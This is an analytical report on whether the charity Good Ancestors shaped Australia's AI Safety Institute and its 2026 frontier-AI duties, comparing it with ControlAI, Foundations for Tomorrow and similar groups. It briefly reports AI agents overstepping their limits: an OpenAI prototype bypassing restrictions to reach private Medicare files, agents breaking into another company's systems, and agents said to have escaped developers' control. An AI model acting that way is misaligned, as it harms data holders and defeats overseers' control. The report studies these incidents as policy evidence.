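Ayres and Charlton presented the institute as part of a wider National AI Plan, which followed in December. In the plan's safety chapter, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, the government relied on existing law instead of the mandatory guardrails. Regulators kept responsibility for their own fields and were to report any gaps in the law to the institute. The government also said it would not hesitate to intervene if more regulation proved necessary.

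The institute is less powerful than early reports suggested, because the plan leaves enforcement to regulators. Dudley-Nicholson, in *National AI safety hub to manage risks, deliver rewards*, reported for AAP that it would ensure businesses did not break the rules. The official announcement, *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* (Ayres and Charlton, 2025), similarly promised that it would have the "capability to ensure" that AI companies complied with the law.

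The institute's budget is A$29.8 million over four years from 2025–26, and then A$7.9 million a year. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources gave a senator the same total in its *Table Request from Canavan to Secretary DISR*. The A$29.9 million figure that sometimes appears probably comes from adding the rounded yearly amounts, and ADM+S's figure of A$29.4 million is slightly low.

| Financial year | Funding |
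|---|---|
| 2025–26 | A$3.6 million |
| 2026–27 | A$10.5 million |
| 2027–28 | A$7.8 million |
| 2028–29 | A$8.0 million |
| From 2029–30 | A$7.9 million a year |

Funding therefore peaks in 2026–27, well above the average of about A$7.4 million a year. That is the only year in which the institute gets more than A$10 million. More than half of the specialists Good Ancestors surveyed said they wouldn't want to work there if its annual budget were below that amount. According to the campaign, Britain's institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff.

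Ayres had expected the institute to be running early in 2026, but it seems to have started a few months later. In April the department held information sessions about setting it up, and in May it signed agreements with the British and Canadian institutes. In July, Charlton said in *AI Safety Forum* that the institute was already testing frontier models in its first month of operations. Paul Salmon was about to start as head of safety science research, and other staff had worked at the British institute and Google DeepMind. The institute was also working on two research projects. One, with the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, is about what can go wrong when many AI agents interact. The other, led by CSIRO, is about how people can oversee and check very capable systems.

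### The return of regulation in July 2026

Charlton told the same audience that the government would pursue AI safety through existing regulators, giving them new powers where needed. Days later, on 15 July, Prime Minister Albanese and colleagues went further and announced a set of Australian Standards for AI. A new Office of AI in the prime minister's department would draft the standards, and ministers expected to bring legislation to Parliament in early 2027. Information Age called the announcement a "significant policy pivot", and the law firm White & Case's *Australian AI Update* (2026) also described a change of course.

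The speech covered much more than dangerous AI models. Albanese promised rules on data centres' energy use, control for artists over their work, and less dependence on "foreign monopolies". A summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026), adds defence and misuse by extremists. State premiers discussed the planned laws and agreed that governments needed to manage the effects of large data centres on energy, water and land, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Meeting of National Cabinet* (2026).

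On 20 August both houses of Parliament set up a joint select committee on AI. Webb, Newcomb and colleagues (2026), in *From patchwork to playbook*, thought the committee's recommendations might influence AI regulation for years. Submissions closed on 14 September. In a petition hosted by the campaign group GetUp, critics complained that this left 16 working days to address 14 terms of reference, and suspected that the two major parties had already settled the findings. At least one committee member was sympathetic to Good Ancestors. Kate Chaney, the only independent, had earlier called for a much bigger budget for the institute and signed the campaign's letter on DNA screening. It is unclear whether Good Ancestors gave evidence to the committee.

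### The Medicare incident and the November proposals

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a website that publishes Medicare statistics. The agent, a prototype in training, bypassed restrictions to reach a section with private files, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reported that the agent also affected other federal and state data collections. Mayger (2026) wrote in *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* that the information was not sensitive personal data, and Albanese called the direct effects minor.

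What angered ministers was the delay. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it wrote to a general email address that staff checked once a day. The government ordered a rapid review, and on 10 November it accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced a new law. The law firm's account in Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six duties for frontier AI companies:

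- keep their systems secure throughout development and use;
- identify and manage serious risks from their models;
- allow independent evaluation of the models;
- report incidents to the government rapidly;
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks;
- adapt to new standards and rules as the technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties". The AI Safety Institute would assess the models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The review also suggested a criminal offence for a company that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from causing harm. Ministers did not publish a draft bill, a starting date or a definition of which companies would be covered, so the plans could still change before Parliament votes.

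### What the campaign would have changed

One can compare each step with what would probably have happened if the campaign had mattered a great deal, and if it had not.

| Step | If the campaign mattered | If it did not | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, May 2024 | Australia goes further than other signatories | Australia signs the common text | Common text |
| Election, May 2025 | Labor promises an institute | Labor avoids the question | No promise |
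| Institute, November 2025 | Ministers adopt details that campaigners had proposed | A standard institute | Mostly standard |
| National AI Plan, December 2025 | An institute and an AI Act | Whichever costs less and has fewer opponents | Institute only |
| Prime minister's speech, July 2026 | Severe AI risks are the main reason for a law | Other concerns are the main reason | Mostly other concerns |
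| Joint committee, August 2026 | A politician close to the campaign starts it | A major party starts it for its own reasons | The Opposition claims it |
| Six duties, November 2026 | Ministers propose them before a scandal | Ministers propose them after one | After |

Most of these results suggest that the campaign made little difference. The test could understate its effect, though, because it would not detect private lobbying or a campaign that only kept an idea under discussion until a minister needed it.

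### Why the institute came when it did

The Seoul commitment is the best alternative explanation for the institute. Ministers cited it, and they would have had little reason to pretend that an 18-month-old declaration mattered to them. Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore signed the same text and set up institutes without help from Good Ancestors. Given its alliances, Australia would probably have eventually set one up without the campaign.

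However, the commitment doesn't explain why Australia acted in November 2025. Pressure from allies had, if anything, weakened by then, because the American government had dropped the word "safety" from its institute's name. The Australian government also had a chance to act in the March Budget but didn't. The campaign's letters are one possible explanation for the change between March and November.

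I think it's more likely that the government had decided against mandatory guardrails and needed another safety measure for its plan. This would explain why it announced the institute just before the plan and gave it no enforcement powers.

Charlton's remarks that day are also consistent with this. He said any rules the government made would be out of date within six or twelve months, whereas an institute could keep learning.

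The campaign also asked for an AI Act, in the same letters, on the same scorecard and probably in many of the same meetings, but in 2025 it got only the institute. The institute was cheap, Australia's allies had their own, and business groups were in favour. The Act had opponents in the technology industry and in Washington. Because the campaign worked hard for both, these differences explain the result better than its efforts do.

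The campaign could still plausibly have played a role. A minister who wants a safety measure at short notice will look for one that experts, businesses and crossbench MPs already support. Campaigners had also spent months calling the loosely worded Seoul Declaration a promise. Charlton called it one too, and may have got that description from them or from his department.

### Other groups that claimed credit

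Several other organisations had asked for an institute. Information Age's *Bravo Australia to establish AI Safety Institute* credited years of advocacy by many experts, industry bodies and politicians, including the Business Council of Australia. UNICEF Australia said it had been urging the government to build AI safety expertise "with children at its heart". The Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering pointed out in *AI Safety Institute a welcome first step towards seizing our AI opportunity* (2025) that its report had recommended an institute.

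The academy's report is unlikely to have caused the decision, because it came out only a week before the announcement and Ayres said that work on the institute had taken months. The Business Council's support is a more plausible alternative explanation. Labor ministers might expect an AI safety charity to want an institute, but support from large companies showed them that the idea carried little political risk. If Good Ancestors helped persuade the council, it deserves some credit for that too, but there is no public evidence that it did.

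Unions have closer ties to Labor than any of these groups, and Ayres is a former union official. But the concerns unions raised were mostly about work. At the announcement, a journalist asked Ayres about finance workers who said employers were introducing AI without guardrails. An institute that tests frontier models does little for those workers. Union influence is easier to see in the institute's broad remit, which includes consulting unions and monitoring everyday harms.

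Some ministers may not have needed persuading. Andrew Leigh, an assistant minister in the Treasury portfolio, published a book on existential risk in 2021, before Good Ancestors began its policy work. In July 2026 he joined Ayres and Charlton in announcing the government's AI safety priorities. There is no evidence that he pushed for the institute, but concern about catastrophic risk could clearly reach the government without the charity's help.

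### What campaigners asked for and what they got

If Good Ancestors shaped the institute, some of its more unusual ideas should have survived in the design.

| What the charity or its allies wanted | What the government adopted |
|---|---|
| Tests of advanced AI, safety research and work with other institutes | All three |
| A technical body, not a regulator | Yes |
| A place within existing cyber security arrangements | No, it is in the industry department |
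| A focus on severe or catastrophic harm from frontier AI | Partly, as it also covers everyday harms |
| A$8–50 million a year | Between A$7.8 million and A$10.5 million in a full year |

Australia's institute most closely matches the charity's proposals on features that Britain's institute already had, so officials could have copied them from there. The government mostly chose differently where the charity wanted something more distinctive.

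The research on AI agents is the best evidence that the campaign had an influence. Good Ancestors had told ministerial staff that it and the Gradient Institute had identified agents as a gap in other institutes' work, and the Australian institute then began a project on agents with Gradient. This match is much more specific than a general interest in testing. But Gradient had its own expertise and contacts in government, and could have won the work without Good Ancestors' help.

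### Whether the incident explains the new law

The government didn't know about the Medicare incident until September 2026, so the incident cannot have prompted the institute or the July speech. It explains the November announcement well. In July, Charlton was still defending a system built on existing regulators. By November, ministers wanted a new one, and they published the incident review's recommendations on the same day as the announcement. A law of some kind was already coming, but the incident probably accounts for much of its focus on frontier companies.

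Four of the six duties closely resemble what Good Ancestors had asked for: published safety frameworks, independent checks, incident reports and standards that the government can update. Again, officials had other models to copy, because Europe and California already had rules on frameworks and incidents. The announcement also left out the charity's tougher requirements for open-weight models. The bill will be a better test of the charity's influence. If it is a short Act that lets a minister adopt international standards through delegated legislation, it will look much more like the charity's proposal.

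Good Ancestors warned the Department of Home Affairs in April that voluntary disclosure was unreliable and that the government lacked the information to judge risks from AI. OpenAI's silence over the following Australian winter confirmed this, but ministers announced compulsory reporting only after a company had embarrassed them. iTnews, The Straits Times and Mayger all reported the November plan without quoting the charity or its campaign.

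The Opposition claimed the joint committee as its own idea. In *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, Hastie, Duniam and Violi (2026) said they were pleased that the government had backed the Coalition's initiative. Like Sadler, they had an interest in taking credit, but they could at least show that Parliament had adopted their own proposal.

### How much influence would justify the effort

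Sadler's claim that the institute would not have happened without the campaign is probably too strong. It is plausible that campaigners made the institute somewhat more likely or made it happen sooner, and that might be enough for a donor. If they raised the chance of the institute by five percentage points, they moved about A$1.5 million of public money in expectation over its first four years. If they made it happen six months sooner, Australia gained about A$4 million worth of the institute's work at its long-term budget. Either figure is many times the A$146,000 that Good Ancestors Policy spent in 2023, though its later spending was probably much higher.

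Both figures are illustrations, and they measure spending rather than safety. An institute that repeats tests already done in London would add little, but finding a dangerous fault in a widely used model could be worth far more than the institute's budget.

Records of what ministers discussed in 2025 could show whether anyone mentioned the campaign. Cabinet documents are exempt from freedom of information requests, and the National Archives opens them after 20 years, so historians should be able to read them from 2046.

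## Similar organisations in Australia and abroad

Several other organisations advocate for future generations or work to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. Foundations for Tomorrow and the Australian Parliamentary Group for Future Generations want a commissioner for future generations, as Wales already has. In Britain, Brussels and Geneva, an all-party group of politicians and three policy institutes work on long-term risks. The campaign group ControlAI calls for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

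| Organisation | Whom it wants to protect | Place of AI in its work | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundations for Tomorrow | Australians under 30 and people born by 2100 | Small | A commissioner and an Act |
| Australian Parliamentary Group for Future Generations | Young people and later generations | Not among its listed priorities | A commissioner and an Act |
| All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, Britain | Mainly people not yet born | One of several long-term risks | Long-term thinking in law and policy |
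| Centre for Long-Term Resilience, London | People now alive and later generations | One of its main subjects | Better preparation for extreme risks |
| Future Generations Commissioner for Wales | People in Wales now and later | Small | Attention to long-term effects by public bodies |
| International Center for Future Generations, Brussels | People now alive and later generations | Central | A large public AI laboratory for Europe |
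| Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, Geneva | People now alive and later generations | Central | International cooperation on AI |
| ControlAI, Britain and the United States | Everyone, starting with people now alive | Its only subject | A ban on superintelligence |

### Foundations for Tomorrow and the Australian parliamentary group

Foundations for Tomorrow's *Our Focus* calls Australia a "future majority" country, meaning more people will be born there by 2100 than are alive now. It bases this on a forecast that the population will grow from 26.6 million to 42.9 million. But much of Australia's growth comes from migration. At the recent rate of just under 300,000 births a year, about 22 million Australians would be born by 2100, fewer than are alive today.

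Using 2100 as a cut-off affects how much AI matters. Someone who counts only people up to that year has tens of millions of future Australians to protect, and climate change and housing will affect nearly all of them. Extinction matters far more than climate change or housing to someone who accepts Bostrom's estimate of future lives. A group can therefore care about future generations without a special reason to put AI first.

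Foundations for Tomorrow also asks young people what they want. Its *Awareness to Action* report drew on 10,000 responses from Australians under 30, according to the organisation's *News & Media*, and press coverage of the results focused mostly on climate change. A longtermist charity starts from estimates of risk instead, so the two will often choose different causes even if they describe their aims in the same words.

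Emerging technology is one of Foundations for Tomorrow's three policy areas, but its stated aim there is only to balance progress with ethics. None of its three main recommendations, which are an Act, an independent commissioner and a national conversation about the country's future, is about AI. Its managing director, Taylor Hawkins, criticised the Coalition's vague answer on AI during the 2025 election, but that didn't commit the organisation to supporting an AI safety institute or an AI Act.

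The Australian Parliamentary Group for Future Generations began in February 2023 and has had more than 20 members from several parties. Foundations for Tomorrow is its secretariat. Its listed priorities include a climate duty of care, measures of national wellbeing and a commissioner modelled on the one in Wales. AI isn't a listed priority, though members can take it up separately.

On 10 February 2025 the independent MP Sophie Scamps introduced a Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill, seconded by the Liberal MP Bridget Archer. Foundations for Tomorrow reports that both MPs called its work pivotal to the bill. Credit from named politicians is better evidence than a charity's own claim, but the bill lapsed when the government called an election less than seven weeks later. Archer lost her seat. The parliamentary group continued with new co-chairs from Labor and the Liberals, and at its November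 2025 meeting it launched a discussion paper on the national conversation, the cheapest of the three recommendations.

### The commissioner in Wales

The Welsh legislature passed the Well-being of Future Generations Act in 2015. The Act requires public bodies, such as councils and health boards, to work towards seven national goals and consider the long-term effects of their decisions. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales advises these bodies and can formally review how well a body takes account of later generations. The body must follow any recommendations from the review unless it has a good reason not to or chooses another course of action.

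The commissioner cannot block a decision or fine anyone. In 2019 opponents of a school closure in the Afan Valley tried to rely on the Act in court, but the judge thought its duties were too general to support their case. In the same year, the first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a new motorway near Newport, and the Welsh government cancelled it. The first minister cited cost and environmental damage. Howe's objection may have strengthened the environmental case, but a government short of money could have cancelled the road anyway.

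AI has been a small part of the office's work. *Inequality in a Future Wales* (2021), which it produced with Public Health Wales, discusses automation mainly in terms of which workers would lose from it. The office's powers cover Welsh public bodies, not AI developers. If a health board bought a system to sort patients by urgency, the commissioner could ask how it would affect the service in 20 years, but could not make the developer test the system.

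A commissioner's office with more power might not last. Israel's commissioner, appointed in 2001, could ask parliament for time to give an opinion on a bill, and could in practice delay it. Parliament never appointed a successor after his term ended in 2006, and later abolished the post. Australian campaigners who want a commissioner to influence AI policy would need to secure technical staff and a role in federal legislation for the office, but these would also give ministers more reason to resent it.

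### Two British organisations

Britain's All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations began in 2017 with Cambridge students, who worked with the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Such groups are informal and have no powers in Parliament, though they can hold meetings and publish reports. Lord Bird, the founder of the magazine *The Big Issue*, introduced bills modelled on the Welsh Act, but none became law. The group has claimed some credit for a House of Lords committee on extreme risks, which reported in December 2021. A committee is much easier to obtain than an Act because it costs little and does not commit ministers to any action.

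The Centre for Long-Term Resilience works more like Good Ancestors, in that its specialists write proposals for officials. In June 2021 it published *Future Proof*, co-written by Toby Ord, with recommendations on AI, biosecurity and how governments manage extreme risks. Three months later, the British government said in its national AI strategy that it took the long-term risk of "non-aligned" artificial general intelligence seriously. The report may have influenced the strategy, though researchers at Oxford, Cambridge and the AI companies had been making the same point to officials for years.

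In 2024 the centre proposed that Britain collect reports of AI incidents, as it does for air accidents. Good Ancestors made its most detailed case for the same measure in 2026. Britain has moved slowly on rules of this kind. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, October 2026) described a government still struggling to agree on how far regulation should go and which risks it should address.

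### Brussels and Geneva

The International Center for Future Generations works on AI, biotechnology, neurotechnology and attempts to cool the climate artificially. It has proposed a publicly funded laboratory where European countries would build advanced AI and study how to make it trustworthy. The proposal is called "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory near Geneva, and would cost tens of billions of euros. It would have Europe build more powerful AI, whereas ControlAI wants governments to stop companies from building the most powerful AI.

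Scientists had been calling for a CERN for AI since at least 2018, and in July 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, compared her own plans for AI research to CERN. European leaders therefore already knew the idea when the center published its detailed blueprint in January 2025. Von der Leyen made the comparison again the following month when she announced funding for large computing facilities.

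In September 2024, United Nations members adopted a Declaration on Future Generations and a broader agreement, the Pact for the Future. The declaration uses "future generations" to mean generations that do not yet exist, whereas Foundations for Tomorrow also includes young Australians. Governments promised to consider the long-term effects of their decisions and to use new technology responsibly. The declaration is not legally binding, but governments agreed to review progress at a later meeting.

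Most of the UN's promises on AI were in another text adopted that day, the Global Digital Compact, whose argument depended much less on future generations than the declaration's did. The compact called for an international scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments, and the General Assembly established both within a year, in August 2025. The panel reported in July 2026. According to Weatherall, its concerns included inequality, the concentration of AI in a few hands and AI's effects on how people think.

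The Simon Institute explains AI to diplomats and advises on how the UN could govern it. Small countries often have no AI specialist at their missions in Geneva, so a few well-informed staff can be very useful to them. But when nearly 200 governments negotiate a text, it is almost impossible to tell which parts would have been different without the institute.

### How ControlAI recruits politicians

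ControlAI argues that superintelligence could kill everyone. The statement it asks politicians to sign describes superintelligent AI as a threat to national security and doesn't mention future generations. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* that Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP now in the House of Lords, was leading the campaign to have Britain treat superintelligent AI as a national security threat.

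ControlAI's staff contact politicians they don't know, brief those who agree to meet, and ask them for a public signature. lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* reports 125 signatures between December 2024 and May 2026, with about three staff working on British politicians. Nearly half of those who had not already supported the campaign signed after a meeting. Members of the public sent more than 10,000 emails, which brought in only five to ten signatures. That is discouraging for template email campaigns such as the Uniting Church's with Good Ancestors.

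Members of a group that collaborates with ControlAI wrote the post, and they declare this conflict of interest. They compare the campaign with eight others and call it one of the fastest in recent British politics. Whether it was depends on which signatories are counted, since only 93 of the 125 sat at Westminster and about half of those were unelected peers. The campaign gained about 70 Westminster signatures a year, while the People's Pledge, a 2011 campaign for a referendum on the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about a year. The Pledge started with well-connected leaders and public opinion on its side, so ControlAI's record is still impressive for a small group with an unfamiliar cause.

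Signatures also do not measure influence on ministers. According to the same post, Britain's technology department held 314 meetings about AI over five quarters, none of them with ControlAI. Good Ancestors, by contrast, directs much of its effort at ministers' offices.

Signing the statement also does not mean supporting a ban. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* asks Britain to introduce "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", and a politician could sign it while wanting nothing stronger than safety tests. A letter of 11 September 2026 is better evidence of support for a ban. In it, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back one. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that 15 former ministers had signed the letter.

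### The bills of September 2026

The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the British bill on 8 September. ControlAI had drafted it with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence as a system that could seriously damage Britain's security because it could overpower or evade the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

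Under the draft, anyone who deliberately tried to develop such a system, or recklessly risked doing so, could go to prison for life. A company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. The draft also covers what it calls precursors:

- providers of large amounts of computing power would have to keep records of their customers and report suspicious uses;
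- developers would have to take precautions against making AI better at hacking, manipulating people, raising money or developing dangerous technology without meaningful human control;
- it would be a crime to pursue AI research in which AI systems chose the aims or methods without a person's approval before each main stage.

The rule on AI research would let a company use AI as an assistant. But a court might have to decide whether an engineer who approved a hundred experiments in an afternoon had really considered them.

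In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence on 3 September and introduced it in both houses later that month. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The bill would also create a federal department for AI and pause advanced AI development until the department had staff and rules in place. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison and a "corporate death penalty".

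The pause would affect systems much weaker than superintelligence. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the pause would generally apply to models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a level GPT-4 probably passed in 2023. During the pause, companies could not train or modify these models, or release any that were not yet public.

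ControlAI's part in the American bill is less clear than its part in the British one. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, wrote that the group had shared its own draft with congressional offices from both parties. Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*, a Turkish news article, says that ControlAI advised on the bill, but the sponsors' announcement doesn't mention the group. Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* argues for banning superintelligence while other AI development continues, whereas Sanders and Casar would stop much of that development too.

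Neither bill had good prospects when it was introduced. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills from individual MPs rarely become law, and the British government said this one was not the right approach. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers were open to narrower national security measures. The American bills went to committees and will lapse when a new Congress begins in January 2027. Democrats will then control both houses, and Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for a ban and a pause to top their agenda. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found it unclear what kind of AI legislation the new majority would pursue.

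The letter to Burnham also asked him to seek an international agreement while Britain leads the G20 in 2027. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that controlling AI would be the main goal of that year, according to Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). This partly matches what the signatories wanted, but 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes four guardrails, none of which is a ban. They cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham cited advice from Britain's AI Security Institute and conversations with the heads of AI companies, so he had reasons to act besides the letter.

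### Attainable measures or a ban

Miotti argues for a ban on the grounds that slowing down doesn't remove the danger. If nobody can control a superintelligent system, building one carefully in 2032 will cause the same disaster as building one hastily in 2028. Incident reports would not help much if the first serious incident killed everyone. Sobel wrote in PoliticsHome that such a system would be a "threat actor in its own right", so a country could not gain security by building it first.

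The argument depends on the claim that nobody will learn to control such systems. If safety researchers could solve the problem with ten more years, slowing down would be very valuable. A ban also needs a definition that separates superintelligence from the AI people already use. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, current AI already has traits the American bill would prohibit. The sponsors had cited AI agents that escaped their developers' control as a reason to ban systems able to defeat shutdown commands. They could reply that such systems should be illegal, but the ban would then cover some current technology as well as future technology.

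Some people prefer measures that could win enough votes to pass. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin points out that most American bills need 60 of 100 votes in the Senate, and that overriding a presidential veto takes 67 there and 290 in the House. He thinks measures against the theft of AI models could win that much support, and perhaps also protection for whistleblowers and compulsory incident reports. These measures would give governments information they need to decide whether a ban is necessary. Inspectors would also need to know what a model can do to enforce a ban.

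ControlAI and Sobel also proposed a narrow measure that would let a British minister order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* reports support from more than ten MPs across parties, but the government rejected the idea of a kill switch, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

One can compare the two strategies by multiplying how much a campaign raises the chance of a policy by the share of the risk that the policy would remove. Suppose a campaign makes an incident-reporting law five percentage points more likely, and the law would remove 1% of the risk. The expected reduction in risk is 0.05%. A campaign that makes an effective worldwide ban a tenth of a percentage point more likely achieves the same expected reduction if the ban would remove half the risk. Nobody can measure such a small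 change in the chance of a treaty, so reasonable people can disagree about which campaign to fund. The calculation also leaves out each policy's downsides, which are much greater for a ban if it delays cures.

The campaigns may also affect each other. A call for a ban could make an AI Act look moderate, or make every safety campaigner look extreme. In experiments published in 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg found that a radical group could increase support for a moderate one in the same movement. But the effect came from radical tactics, such as damaging property, not from radical aims. ControlAI has a radical aim but conventional tactics, so these results give little reason to expect it to help Good Ancestors.

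Some policies fall between the two. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three American proposals that would create a regulator to evaluate advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. This could stop a particular superintelligent system without Congress having to define superintelligence in advance, provided the tests detected the danger in time. Good Ancestors also combines the strategies, since it makes nearer-term requests and eventually wants a treaty.

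### What national AI safety institutes cost

Of the attainable measures, governments have most often adopted a safety institute, but they have spent very different amounts on it. The British figure in the table comes from Mint, which reports an annual budget of about £66 million. That is about A$127 million at the exchange rate Weatherall used to convert the institute's 2025 funding of £240 million to around A$460 million. The Australian total, from the Treasury's half-yearly budget update, is slightly higher than the A$29.4 million Weatherall gives.

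| Country | Reported budget | A$ million a year | A$ per resident a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | £66 million a year | About 127 | 1.80 |
| United States | US$10 million a year | About 15 | 0.04 |
| Singapore | A$11 million a year | 11 | 1.80 |
| Canada | A$50 million over five years | 10 | 0.24 |
| Australia | A$29.8 million over four years | 7.45 | 0.27 |

Australia spends about as much per resident as Canada, and far more than the United States. But testing a model costs about the same whatever a country's population, so an institute's total budget is a better guide to what it can do. One country's budget may also include research grants or computing power that a separate agency provides in another.

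Even Britain's institute is small beside the companies it tests. According to Weatherall, OpenAI spent US$19 billion on research and development in 2025, roughly 200 times the institute's annual budget. Mint adds that AI companies give the institute access voluntarily and that it has no power to enforce rules. It has still had some influence, giving Burnham the warning he took to Parliament. That is a point in favour of attainable measures, since a testing body created in 2023 advised a prime minister on much larger dangers three years later.

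### What so few cases can show

These organisations are connected through people, funding and ideas. Toby Ord co-wrote *Future Proof* and later signed the campaign letter on DNA screening that Good Ancestors promoted. Jess Whittlestone, who wrote with Clarke about AI's long-term effects, went on to lead AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Jaan Tallinn, whose grants support several AI policy groups, co-founded the Cambridge centre that helped start the British all-party group. The Australian campaign for a commissioner borrowed its model from Wales, and Howe spoke at one of the campaign's summits. If three of these groups recommend incident reporting, they may not have reached that view independently.

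The groups also worked in different conditions. ControlAI collected its 125 signatures before AI agents from OpenAI broke into another company's systems in July 2026, and the bills came afterwards. A similar campaign in 2022 might have failed, and nobody can tell from the British case alone how much the incident helped. The comparison also favours organisations that survived long enough to become known.

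A small comparison can still disprove general claims. Foundations for Tomorrow shows that concern for future generations doesn't always lead a group to work on AI, while ControlAI campaigns against AI catastrophe without mentioning future generations. ControlAI also shows that a group can ask for a ban and still have access to politicians, because its staff held more than 160 meetings with them and briefed the prime minister's office. It had mostly asked those politicians for regulation, however, so the meetings are weaker evidence of how they would receive a group that began by asking for a ban.

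ControlAI could learn more about its influence by choosing at random which politicians to approach first. For example, it could brief 100 MPs in January and another 100 in July, then compare how often each group asked ministers about AI in between. MPs who talked to their colleagues would make the difference harder to see, but the results would still be better evidence of influence than a count of signatures.
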